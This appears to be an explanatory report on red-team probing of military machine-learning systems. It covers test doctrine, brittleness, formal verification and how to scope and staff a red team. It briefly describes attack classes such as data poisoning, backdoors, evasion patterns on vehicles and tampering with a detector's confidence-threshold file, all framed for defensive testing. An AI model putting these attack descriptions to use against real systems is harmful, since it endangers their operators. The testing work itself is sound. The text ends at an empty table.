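# Red-team testing of military machine learning beyond its expected operating conditions

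## How armed forces test new systems, and what red-team probing adds

Red-team probing of a military machine learning system is a deliberate search for failures and weaknesses by a team independent of the developers, whether or not the system meets its requirements. It supplements the older requirements check, in which testers measure performance against thresholds set in advance. These systems contain at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Armed forces use learned components for tasks such as finding objects in aerial video, navigating driverless vehicles and running electronic warfare equipment.

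A small reconnaissance drone might use a learned detector to mark vehicles in the video it sends back. (The figures below are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.) The contract requires the detector to find at least 90 per cent of the vehicles, and at least 85 per cent of its marks to fall on real vehicles. The testers use images that the developer has never seen, containing 1,000 vehicles. The detector makes 1,020 marks, 920 of them on vehicles. It passes because it has found 92 per cent of the vehicles and about 90 per cent of its marks are right.

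The pass is evidence that, on images like those in the test set, the detector performs on average at least as well as the buyer asked. But the score does not show where the 80 missed vehicles were. Operators can probably tolerate misses scattered at random, but if 70 of the vehicles were under camouflage netting, an enemy with enough netting can hide a column. The test also does not show how the detector behaves over snow, if nobody photographed snow, or how it responds to a pattern painted on a lorry's roof to fool it. The contract sets no threshold for any of these conditions, so the detector cannot fail because of them.

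### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces had an established way of testing aircraft and weapons long before they bought components built with machine learning. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies report, gives a good short account of it. The Department of the Air Force (DAF), which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force, requested the report. Each programme has a master plan that lists thresholds, evaluation criteria and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue.

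Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on the design. Testers check components, subsystems and how the hardware and software work together, both to verify technical specifications and to inform the engineers. In operational testing, typical users try the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether they can accomplish the mission with it. For the drone, developmental testers would run the detector on stored images and then on the drone's own processor. Operational testers would give the drone to an infantry company for two weeks and count the vehicles the soldiers found.

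Aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental testing and then operational testing, with no overlap. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing returns to the developmental phase. This sequence suits learned components poorly because developers retrain models as conditions change, so the model in the field in June may not be the one that passed in March. The National Academies found no clear line between the two phases for AI. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the academies' committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI-enabled systems and that it did not yet have equally proven replacements.

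Both phases refer to an operating envelope, the range of conditions and tasks within which the system should work. For autonomous systems, engineers often call it the operational design domain. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives two examples. An aircraft's envelope might consist of an altitude range, a range of cruising speeds and permissible weather. An artillery piece's might consist of minimum and maximum range, required precision and maximum rate of fire. The drone's envelope might be daylight, 100 to 400 metres above the ground, temperate country and no heavy rain.

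Testers cannot try every combination of conditions inside a system's operating envelope, so they use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a limited set of test conditions and inferring performance between them. The inference is sound if performance changes smoothly between tested points, as it usually does in physical systems but often does not in learned components.

### How a model learns, and how testers score it

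The developers of the drone's detector start with a model that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters; a vision model can have hundreds of millions. They feed it aerial images in which people have marked every vehicle, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve a numerical score. Nobody writes a rule for what a lorry looks like, and the individual parameters generally have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect. The detector's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. For example, a model trained without images from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather (National Academies, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, 2023).

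A model can also do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, and then do badly on new ones. Developers guard against this by dividing their data into three parts. The algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training data. Developers use the validation data to track progress and adjust settings such as the number of layers in the network. They hold back the test data, typically 10 to 30 per cent of the total, until training is over, and the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on new images. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new images come from the same sorts of places, seasons and cameras as the old ones.

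*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, adds a fourth portion of data, the independent test data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test data so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Only the testers hold the independent test data, which must have no items in common with the other sets. These data must also include some out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. For the drone, a few hundred images of vehicles in snow would be enough.

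The drone's contract uses two scores, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds (920 of 1,000), and precision is the share of its marks that are right (920 of 1,020). Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when the thing sought is rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. Developers can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse, by changing how confident the detector must be before it marks something. The right balance depends on the mission. The National Academies suggest that targeting may call for high precision, even if that lowers recall, and surveillance for high recall. Each of these scores sums up a whole set of images in one number, which does not show where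 the failures are.

### What a red team does

In the war games of the Cold War, red was the colour of the Soviet side, and its players were called the red team. The practice later spread to live training and then to computer networks. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) cites two precedents for red-teaming AI. One is "red air", in which aircrews play the enemy in training, a practice the US Air Force had by then used for some 40 years. The other is the cyber red team, which attacks its own side's networks to help the defenders improve. The Pentagon's operational test office uses cyber red teams extensively, including in the exercises of operational commands.

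Red teams for AI came later. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from a fellowship at MIT, asked which organisation defended the service's algorithms, and learned that none did. In September 2021 DeHenre published a short article calling for an AI red team, in which experienced operators would attack the software as an adversary would. Two years later the operational test office still had no red team specifically for AI, according to the National Academies, although the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had produced a red-teaming handbook by then.

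*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), a conference talk from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, distinguishes test and evaluation from assessment, which is what a red team adds. Test and evaluation compares a system with its requirements or specifications and validates measurable quantities. For a learned component, this means measuring performance on a validation data set and checking that certain defences are in place. An assessment, a term Smith took from cybersecurity, looks for vulnerabilities and their impacts "even if specifications and requirements are met". For a learned component, it examines performance on real-world data and weakness against possible attacks.

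A requirements check ends once the measurements are in, and the system either passes or fails. A red-team assessment has no natural stopping point and no passing result. It produces a list of weaknesses and their consequences, and someone then has to decide which weaknesses matter.

In practice, requirements checks and red-team probing overlap. A requirements check will expose any attack that pushes performance below the threshold, which is why the National Academies count tests on held-out data as a defence against some attacks. It will miss a backdoor, hidden misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the model scores normally without the trigger. Red-team findings can also become requirements. Once a red team has discovered that the drone's detector fails over snow, the testers can add snow to the test set and give it a threshold. The requirements check then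 covers snow, and the red team has to look for other failures.

### One name for three jobs

"Red teaming" can refer to at least three kinds of work, so a programme that orders it without specifying which kind may get only one.

In stress testing, testers vary the weather, light, background and sensor noise until the system fails, with no opponent involved. The National Academies compare this to stress testing hardware, which establishes the operating envelope of the system as delivered rather than as specified. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a similar method, "sequential red-teaming", in which testers use each result to help choose the next trial and look for "failure modes lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan".

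A simulated attack assumes an enemy with aims, knowledge and some access. The National Academies call for AI red teams that can emulate a peer competitor and that presume an attack at every stage of the system's life, from the training data to the model in the field. The presence of an enemy changes how much a given failure matters. Suppose the drone's detector fails in one situation out of ten thousand. Operators may reasonably accept that failure if the situation arises only by chance, but an enemy who can identify the situation and recreate it can make the detector fail at will.

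Challenging a plan's assumptions is the oldest of the three in spirit and the least technical. A headquarters appoints people to argue against a plan before the commander commits to it. For the drone, they would ask about everything around the detector, such as whether the analyst will have time to look at each mark and whether the plan depends on a radio link that an enemy will jam.

A case study by Bowers and Thomas in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a review similar to red-teaming, though it goes by another name. The system was an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, and it had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight test, a team of experts reviewed the control arrangements again using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how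 each command could lead to harm if given wrongly, too early, too late or not at all. They found 50 further safety-critical issues that the mandatory processes had left in place, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some of the handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning the aircraft safely to human control may not have been safe. This is one case, chosen to illustrate the method's merits, so it cannot show how often such a review is useful.

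### Who asks for probing, and with what force

Most of the detailed public guidance comes from the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The American documents that mention red-teaming AI are advisory, but the binding manual requires much of the same work without using the term. This matters when judging whether a programme met its obligations.

The most explicit call for red teams is in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full report that contains the academies' chapters. The committee recommended that the Department of the Air Force set up a standing activity for red-teaming AI, test systems against the threats it uncovers, and invest in response to its findings. The teams were to be independent but also an integral part of the test organisation. Air Force leaders asked for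 this advice but are not obliged to take it.

Manual 5000.101 does oblige. Under it, live fire testing (the branch concerned with whether a system survives attack and how much damage it does) must include four techniques against AI:

- poisoning, or tampering with the data behind a model;
- evasion, or deceiving the model into a wrong result;
- interrogation, or querying the system to obtain information;
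- extraction, or retrieving specific information from data.

Test plans must also account for conditions that may push the system outside its expected bounds. Any reasonable description of red-team work would include this, but the manual's procedures never use the term, so a reader who searches them for "red team" could wrongly conclude that the department requires no simulated attack on AI.

Directive 3000.09 of 2023, also binding, covers weapons with autonomous functions and requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. According to the excerpt that the Department of Defense reprints in its autonomy guidebook, testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which goes beyond the specification. Testing must also confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", but a team could fully meet that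 clause by checking the system against its requirements.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, is a directive in which "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended good practice. The ministry softened it in a cover note, describing it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry asked teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, so a project with such a plan can fall short of a "must" and still be following instructions.

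The European Defence Agency, which helps the defence ministries of EU member states cooperate, also works on trustworthy AI. It cannot impose test rules on those ministries, so its recommendations are advisory too.

| Document | Issued | Force | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, Air Force report | September 2023 | Advice | AI in the US Air and Space Forces | Other services |
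| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | November 2024 | Directive | All UK defence projects that include AI | Detailed guidance, which belongs to Part 2 |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding | Operational and live fire testing, mainly of supervised learning (training on labelled examples) | Generative AI; reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Department of Defense, AI guidebook | February 2025 | Advice | Developmental testing of systems with machine learning | Systems whose only AI is hand-written rules; full treatment of generative AI |
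| Department of Defense, autonomy guidebook | September 2025 | Advice | Testing of military systems that act physically on their own, mainly in development | Business systems; decision aids that do not physically act |

Small differences in how a system is used can change which guidance applies. The autonomy guidebook covers the drone's detector if it steers the drone towards what it has found, but not if it only draws boxes on an analyst's screen. Language models are a larger gap because Manual 5000.101 does not cover generative AI.

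The two governments wrote all four of their documents expecting to revise them, so the original editions may no longer be in force in late 2026. The UK ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 edition was due by November 2026. The US department plans to extend Manual 5000.101 to generative AI and reinforcement learning once test procedures for them mature, and to keep updating both guidebooks. A test team should confirm the current edition with the issuing office before it starts, and record in its test plan which edition it used.

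## Why a learned component can meet its requirements and still fail

Testers try a system in some conditions and infer how it will perform in the rest, including those that fall between the ones they tried. This works well for most military equipment. In its AI guidebook of February 2025, the Department of Defense argues that it works much less well for learned components, which therefore need red-team probing as well as a requirements check.

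### Inferring performance between test points

Suppose the drone's testers fly it at 100, 250 and 400 metres, and the detector finds 95, 92 and 87 per cent of the vehicles. (These figures, like the others for the drone, are invented.) The testers did not fly at 175 metres, but they estimate a result between 93 and 94 per cent because that height is halfway between the first two. They calculate a margin of error from the scatter of results in repeated flights. Design of experiments extends this reasoning to many factors at once. It assumes that performance changes continuously from one test point to the next, and that the scatter at the test points indicates how wrong the estimates between them can be.

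Engineers know most of the places where physical systems break these assumptions. They know from physics that the performance of aircraft and artillery shells can change rapidly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. Human-factors research has shown that two-way voice communication becomes much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers therefore know where to put extra test points.

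In many learned components, a small change in the input can cause a sharp change in the output, a property engineers call brittleness. In most cases no theory predicts where these sharp changes will occur. Bad results can occur intermittently throughout the operating envelope, not just near its limits, where testers would look first. The drone's detector could do well at 100, 250 and 400 metres and fail at 140 metres when the sun is low. The Department of Defense concludes that design of experiments tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are, and to miss their worst behaviour.

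Brittleness also makes failures hard to repeat. If a slightly different shadow can change the detector's output, testers who fly the same route the next morning may not see the failure again, because they cannot reproduce the exact input.

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, that testers must know what causes a system's behaviour to interpolate between test conditions. Aerospace engineers are confident that the factors they vary in a flight test are the ones that drive an aircraft's performance, but testers of a learned component lack that assurance. The roadmap gives the example of a driverless car trained and tested only where the ground rises at the edge of the road, such as at a kerb. The car may have learned to detect the rise instead of the edge. It would then seem to detect road edges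 well until it reached a cliff, where the ground does not rise, and drove off.

To a tester who thinks the car detects road edges, its behaviour seems to change abruptly at the cliff, though it is entirely regular in terms of ground height. Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat any surprise, including good performance, as evidence that they have misunderstood what the system responds to. This advice is most useful after a failure has turned up. If the testers can identify the factor that matters, they can vary it and interpolate again. The advice helps less when changing a few pixels changes the system's answer, since there may be no factor that a person could name.

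### Average and worst-case performance

Design of experiments can still be useful. The detector's average recall over a thousand images at 175 metres may well be close to the estimate even if its results vary sharply from image to image, because many of those variations cancel out. The Department of Defense accepts that the method might serve for average performance, but it asks for a separate test of worst-case performance, which is how badly the system does under the least favourable conditions considered. It recommends sequential red-teaming for that test.

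Testers need to keep the two sets of results separate. A team that tests wherever the detector looks weak will record far more failures than operators would see in ordinary use, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail for them. The flights at fixed heights do give an estimate, but they could miss the worst failure.

How much the worst case matters depends on the mission. It may be rare enough for commanders to accept, or it may occur just when the mission depends on the system. Developers can sometimes reduce extreme errors by allowing a somewhat higher average error, but they need someone who knows the mission to tell them which errors are intolerable.

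### When the requirement measures the wrong thing

A component can also behave smoothly and still fail its users if its requirement poorly reflects what they need. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector that regularly samples the air and analyses the samples with machine learning. The contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, so training penalises missed attacks heavily, which tends to make the detector raise the alarm more readily. If it takes one sample a minute and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of them, soldiers will put on their masks unnecessarily about 14 times a day. They will soon ignore the detector or switch it off, even though it meets its requirement.

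A limit on false alarms would help, but the developers would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, and the commander may disagree with their choice. The department suggests that they train several trial versions with different penalties to show which combinations of detection and false alarms are achievable. The version that appears to have the best balance may not suit the mission.

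### When the test data share the gaps of the training data

Held-out test data cannot reveal what is missing from the whole collection of images. If every image comes from a place with kerbs, the held-out images do too, and a car that detects kerbs instead of road edges will pass the test.

Collecting more images narrows such gaps but cannot close them. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a review from Virginia Tech, points out that the range of possible inputs is too large to cover and that testers often have no reliable way to determine the right answer for a new input. It also repeats an old rule of software testing, that passing every test does not show that software has no faults. The out-of-distribution inputs that Manual 5000.101 requires are only a partial remedy, because testers can include only the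 conditions they think of, such as snow.

### When equally good models differ

Developers who train the same detector twice, changing only the random numbers that start the process, will get two different models. Both may find 92 per cent of the vehicles in the test images. D'Amour and colleagues (first circulated in 2020; *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2022) called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on data held out from training but behave differently in use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that such models diverged under stress tests despite equivalent held-out performance. D'Amour and colleagues argued that a model's credibility must rest on stress tests rather than held-out accuracy.

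*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial data, connects this idea with what the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which several coherent accounts of the same events coexist. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally accurate forecasting models can predict different courses of events. Neither paper deals with military systems, but the effect arises from how models learn from limited data, and a drone's detector also learns from limited data.

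*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a form of the problem that is especially awkward for testers, in which two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one detector might recognise a lorry by its outline and another by its shadow. They would agree on every image taken in sunshine but disagree in overcast weather, when the lorry casts no clear shadow.

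Testers can use such disagreement to find faults by running several versions of a model on the same inputs and examining the cases where the answers differ. Software engineers call this differential testing, and according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, researchers have used it on steering models for driverless vehicles. Testers do not need to know the right answers in advance. However, the method finds a fault only if at least one version behaves differently from the others, and versions trained on the same snowless images may all make the same mistake in snow.

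Underspecification also affects retraining. If the developers retrain the detector in May and it scores 92 per cent again, it may still fail in different places from the model the red team examined in March.

### What a clean test record shows

Testers who see no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose they count only serious failures, such as missing an entire convoy, and see none in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 trials without a serious failure, the upper limit is about 0.15 per cent.

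The limit holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. Two thousand video frames of one convoy on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 2,000. If all the trials took place in summer, the limit does not apply to winter.

Even with good sampling, a serious failure can escape. Imagine that the detector overlooks every convoy when three things coincide:

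- the drone is between 130 and 160 metres up, a tenth of its permitted range of heights;
- the sun is within one particular tenth of its range of angles;
- the ground is of one particular type out of 20 equally common ones.

The failures then fill 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/20 of the space of conditions, or 1/2,000 (0.05 per cent). If the testers choose 2,000 sets of conditions evenly at random, they have about a 37 per cent chance (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) of missing this region every time. They need about 5,990 tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. If they fly only at 100, 250 and 400 metres, they will never hit it, however often they repeat the flights.

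| Share of conditions that cause failure | Chance that 2,000 random tests all miss it | Random tests for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically nil | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 37% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 29,956 |

Testers can run thousands of trials in simulation but seldom in the air. A sequential search may need far fewer if the detector gives some warning, such as confidence scores that fall as conditions approach those where it fails, because testers can follow the decline. Without such a warning, the search is little better than picking conditions at random.

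If conditions arise by chance, one convoy in 2,000 escapes notice. An enemy who knows the pocket of conditions in which the drone misses convoys can choose to move them only over the right ground and at the right hour. Only the drone's height is then left to chance, and one convoy in ten gets through. If the enemy also knows the drone's usual height, nearly all the convoys may get through, and average performance over the whole operating envelope is then irrelevant. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs in a similar way, by training opponents to steer them into positions the programs handle badly.

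### Would better requirements be enough?

One reply is that all these failures show only that somebody wrote a poor contract. A better one would set thresholds for snow, netting, each band of heights and robustness. Much of this is right. The chemical-agent detector's requirement was badly chosen, and a better one would fix the problem. Engineers can also measure robustness, usually by comparing a model's outputs for representative inputs with its outputs for slightly altered copies. The drone's contract could specify that a 5 per cent change in brightness must not alter more than one mark in a hundred. The requirements check would then expose one kind of brittleness before any red team started work.

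But such a threshold covers only the alterations that someone thought to list, applied to the images available. A detector can perform consistently over green fields as the brightness changes and still be useless over snow.

The Department of Defense notes that some engineers use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable performance in the worst case. If a buyer wants the second but writes a test for the first, the worst case goes untested. Meeting a threshold set for the model may also be weak evidence about the whole system, because the model's interactions with other components and with its operators can produce behaviour that it does not show alone.

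The buyer could require that the detector never miss a convoy anywhere in its operating envelope. This requirement is clear and may be right for some systems, but no amount of sampling can confirm it. Someone has to search for a violation or prove that there is none.

### Can proof replace the search?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including those that nobody has tried. For a neural network, the usual approach is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, one unit of the network might compute 2a − b and output the result, or zero if it is negative. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5, and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.9. A verification program carries such ranges through every layer to the final score. If the lowest possible score for "vehicle" is still above the threshold,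 the network will report a vehicle for every input in the set.

The calculated ranges widen from layer to layer because they allow for combinations of values that cannot occur together. They are often too wide to settle the question, in which case the program splits the set of inputs into smaller pieces and examines each one. It stops when it has proved the property for every piece, found an input that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time. Methods that guarantee a definite answer scale poorly, as *Veriphi* (2026) notes, and looser approximations scale better.

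As an example of how large a network can be verified, the Department of Defense's guidebook cites a program from 2018 that verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons. The field has advanced since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest between verification programs. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

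These figures need careful interpretation. Nearly a third of the problems concerned small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 concerned the large image classifier, and some of those altered a single pixel. One set tested two image classifiers built as vision transformers, a type of network common in current vision systems. Both were very small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Other sets included larger networks with vision-transformer parts, but those networks had only four or five inputs.

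The number of inputs matters as much as the number of parameters when trying to prove that a network satisfies a stated property. One set of problems used networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Another set came from control tasks with two to six inputs, where the property had to hold over the entire permitted range of states. For controllers this small, a proof can replace the search for violations.

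An image gives a network thousands of inputs, so proofs for vision networks mostly cover tiny changes around chosen images. In one set of problems, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof shows that the detector is robust to tiny changes in one image, but it does not cover other images, including those taken in snow.

Some developers restrict a network's design to make the stability of its answers easier to prove. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks whose outputs cannot change by more than their inputs do. If the top-scoring answer leads by a wide enough margin, no input change below a certain size can overturn it, and that size is simple to calculate even for a very large network. The largest network, with 2 billion parameters, correctly classified 57.0 per cent of the images it was tested on from ImageNet, a standard collection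 of photographs. For 41.2 per cent, its answer was both correct and provably stable under small changes. For a version trained for changes about seven times as large, these figures fell to 41.0 and 22.4 per cent.

Even the larger change is slight. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the researchers limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size shifts each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps that a computer normally stores, which is far less than camouflage netting changes an image.

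A deeper obstacle is that nobody can define the set of all images of lorries under netting in terms of pixel values. Researchers have tried to get round this by training a second network to generate images from a few settings, such as the distance of a vehicle, and verifying the two networks together. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but only testing can show whether those images match what a real camera would record.

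Proofs also depend on the software and arithmetic behind them. Verification programs contain bugs, and Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the program that came fourth, compared with one from the winner. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the threshold may not hold on the real machine. A proof applies only to the trained model that was checked. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that provable robustness varies greatly between models that differ only in their random starting numbers, so developers who retrain a model must verify it again.

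In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the department's guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) expect proofs from formal methods to rule out some classes of problem early in development, making some testing unnecessary. They leave open whether testers can describe brittleness and worst-case performance well enough to support certification. On the evidence available in 2026, testers sometimes can for a small controller with a handful of inputs, but not for a detector that works from camera images.

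Anyone told that a model is "formally verified" should ask exactly which property was verified, for which inputs, and in how many cases the verification program ran out of time. Those unfinished cases are neither passes nor failures, and they are a sensible place for a red team to start.

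## Setting the scope, choosing the team and securing access

A red team that attacks whatever it can reach may find only problems that don't matter to the system's users. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, set out an eight-step procedure that begins with what those users care about. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, adapted the steps from an existing red-team method. They describe their version as an initial set of considerations and report no trial of it, so the case for it rests on its reasoning.

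The procedure covers the learned component and the files, computers and data feeds around it. It assumes that someone else will assess the cybersecurity of the whole system. American programmes should check the US War Department's manual on cyber developmental test and evaluation when they plan that assessment (Jamison, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, March 2026).

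### Goal, scope and threat model

The first step is to write down what the system is for, how the learned component contributes, and what the assessment must find out. In the simple format from Smith's conference talk, specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it meet the stakeholders, list their concerns and write down the consequence of each, and the stakeholders rate them. A team that skips this step has no basis for ranking its findings, and would treat a trick that makes the detector draw its box slightly too large as seriously as one that hides a lorry.

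The scope also includes at least one threat model, a statement of what an opponent wants, knows and can reach. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises red teams to make the threat model as specific as they can, base it on intelligence about real opponents, and keep to it. The paper also criticises AI red teams for often concentrating on the model and ignoring easier routes to the same end. For example, an enemy who can hide a lorry under a tarpaulin has little need to compute a pattern that fools the detector.

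The team can judge a draft threat model by what it rules out. "A capable adversary tries to defeat the detector" doesn't exclude any attacks. If the adversary is instead "a battalion commander with paint, netting and two days' notice, who has never seen the software", the team can set aside most of the research literature on attacks and knows it needs to buy netting. The intelligence behind such a profile may be wrong or out of date, which is a good reason to write several threat models of different strengths.

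Threat models cover adversaries, so they will not include hazards such as snow and glare. The scope needs a separate entry for failures not caused by an enemy, or a team of attack specialists may never look for them.

### Rules of engagement

Before work starts, the red team and the organisation that owns the system agree on rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, these cover the scope, threat models, permitted methods and legal position. They also prohibit certain actions, to prevent accidental damage, and specify who is told about a weakness, when, and who is responsible for fixing it. Team members who act in good faith get legal protection.

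The rules also bind the owner. Without them, a programme manager who dislikes the early findings can narrow the scope halfway through. But the rules affect the results too. If they bar the team from touching the ground station, the test may miss the easiest way in, and the final report will make the system look safer than it is unless it mentions the restriction.

### Who should be on the team

The second step is to choose the team. Smith and colleagues want experts in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system and the field in which it is used. Under Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, the working group that plans a programme's tests must include experts in AI, learning models and the related data.

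For the drone, a machine-learning specialist would notice that the training images all came from one summer, and an attack specialist would notice that anyone with the maintenance password can replace the model. Someone who knows camouflage could say which tricks a real column would use, and a drone operator could say whether an analyst watching three screens would spot the vehicles anyway. Smith and colleagues rate access to end users as only "nice to have", which seems too low for a team that has to judge the effect on a mission.

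People who can attack both models and ordinary software seem scarce. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or breaking into it by conventional means. The review covered published work, so it may not reflect what military teams do in private.

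Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI and cybersecurity red teams should merge. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The argument for merging is stronger for military equipment, because an enemy who can overwrite the model does not need to find inputs that make it fail.

### Independence and its cost

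Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of both the developers and the people who run the mission. Otherwise members may soften their findings to protect their careers or working relationships.

An independent team lacks the developers' knowledge of the system. It cannot tell from the finished system which images the developers discarded or which settings they tried and abandoned, and it may need weeks to work out what a developer could explain in an afternoon. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing the developers. Smith's talk also lists a developer among the possible team members, which is hard to reconcile with independence. A workable compromise is for the developer to answer questions but have no say over the choice of tests or the wording of findings. The team should also write its own list of suspected weaknesses before the interview, because developers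 can describe only the failures they know about.

### From the first documents to the final report

The third step is to gather information before anyone starts working with the system. The team reads the documentation, interviews the developers and searches public sources for known weaknesses in that type of model. It then lists the suspected risks, each with a likely consequence and a provisional rating. Without this list, the team will spend scarce test time rediscovering weaknesses that are already documented.

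In discovery and scanning, the team maps where data enter, where the model runs, where the system stores its settings and results, and where someone could interfere. It also checks whether the system contains any learned components, since the owner may not have disclosed them all. The software libraries that the system loads are a useful clue. A team that skips this mapping may study the model for weeks and miss a plain settings file that holds the detector's confidence threshold. An attacker could effectively disable the detector by raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, without changing the model.

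The vulnerability and performance assessment turns the map into a test plan with three parts:

- For the supporting infrastructure, the team asks whether someone could swap the saved model, edit its settings or alter its data.
- For deliberate attack, it selects the methods that the threat models allow.
- For performance, it compares the training and evaluation data with data from the place of use, reviews the code and, if possible, trains the model again.

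Retraining the model shows whether the developers' result is repeatable and gives the team a second model for differential testing. Without a plan, the team's trials will follow its members' habits, and nobody will be able to say what the trials covered.

During exploitation the team carries out the plan and records the effects on the model and everything downstream. The downstream effects matter because a detector that loses a lorry for one frame may do no harm if the tracking software has stored its last position. Smith asks teams to note how easy, stealthy and feasible each attack is, and to describe it in the customer's own terms. If the team stops at the plan, the programme can dismiss its list of attacks as theoretical.

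For the impact analysis, the team returns to the stakeholders and matches its findings to their original concerns. It also reports risks that nobody had raised and proposes remedies, and it may go back to any earlier step if it finds a gap. Without this analysis, the programme receives error rates and has to guess what they mean for the mission.

The final report should contain enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It should also list what the team could not assess and the risk that this leaves. Otherwise, readers will probably assume that parts the report doesn't mention, such as the ground station, are sound.

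### How much the team should see

With full (white-box) access, the team can examine the model's parameters, code and training data. With output-only (black-box) access, it can only submit images and see the resulting marks. Many arrangements lie in between, such as letting the team see the detector's confidence scores, which can guide a search, but not its parameters.

Giving the red team full access, including the source code, partly makes up for its shortage of time. Most enemies will not have the source code, but an enemy may have years and a captured drone, while a red team may have six weeks. Full access also makes a failed attack more informative. If a team that could see everything found no way to hide a lorry, that is better evidence that the model is robust than the same result from a team that could only submit images, though it is not proof.

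Full access can produce attacks that no real opponent could mount. To address this, the team can search for attacks with full access and then repeat each successful one with only the knowledge that the threat model allows.

### What the team needs

Smith and colleagues rate how important 14 resources are to each part of the assessment. "Low" means optional, and "medium" means useful but not necessary. "High" means that the team needs the resource but can work around its absence, generally at extra cost. Without a "critical" resource, the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily.

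| Part of the assessment | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
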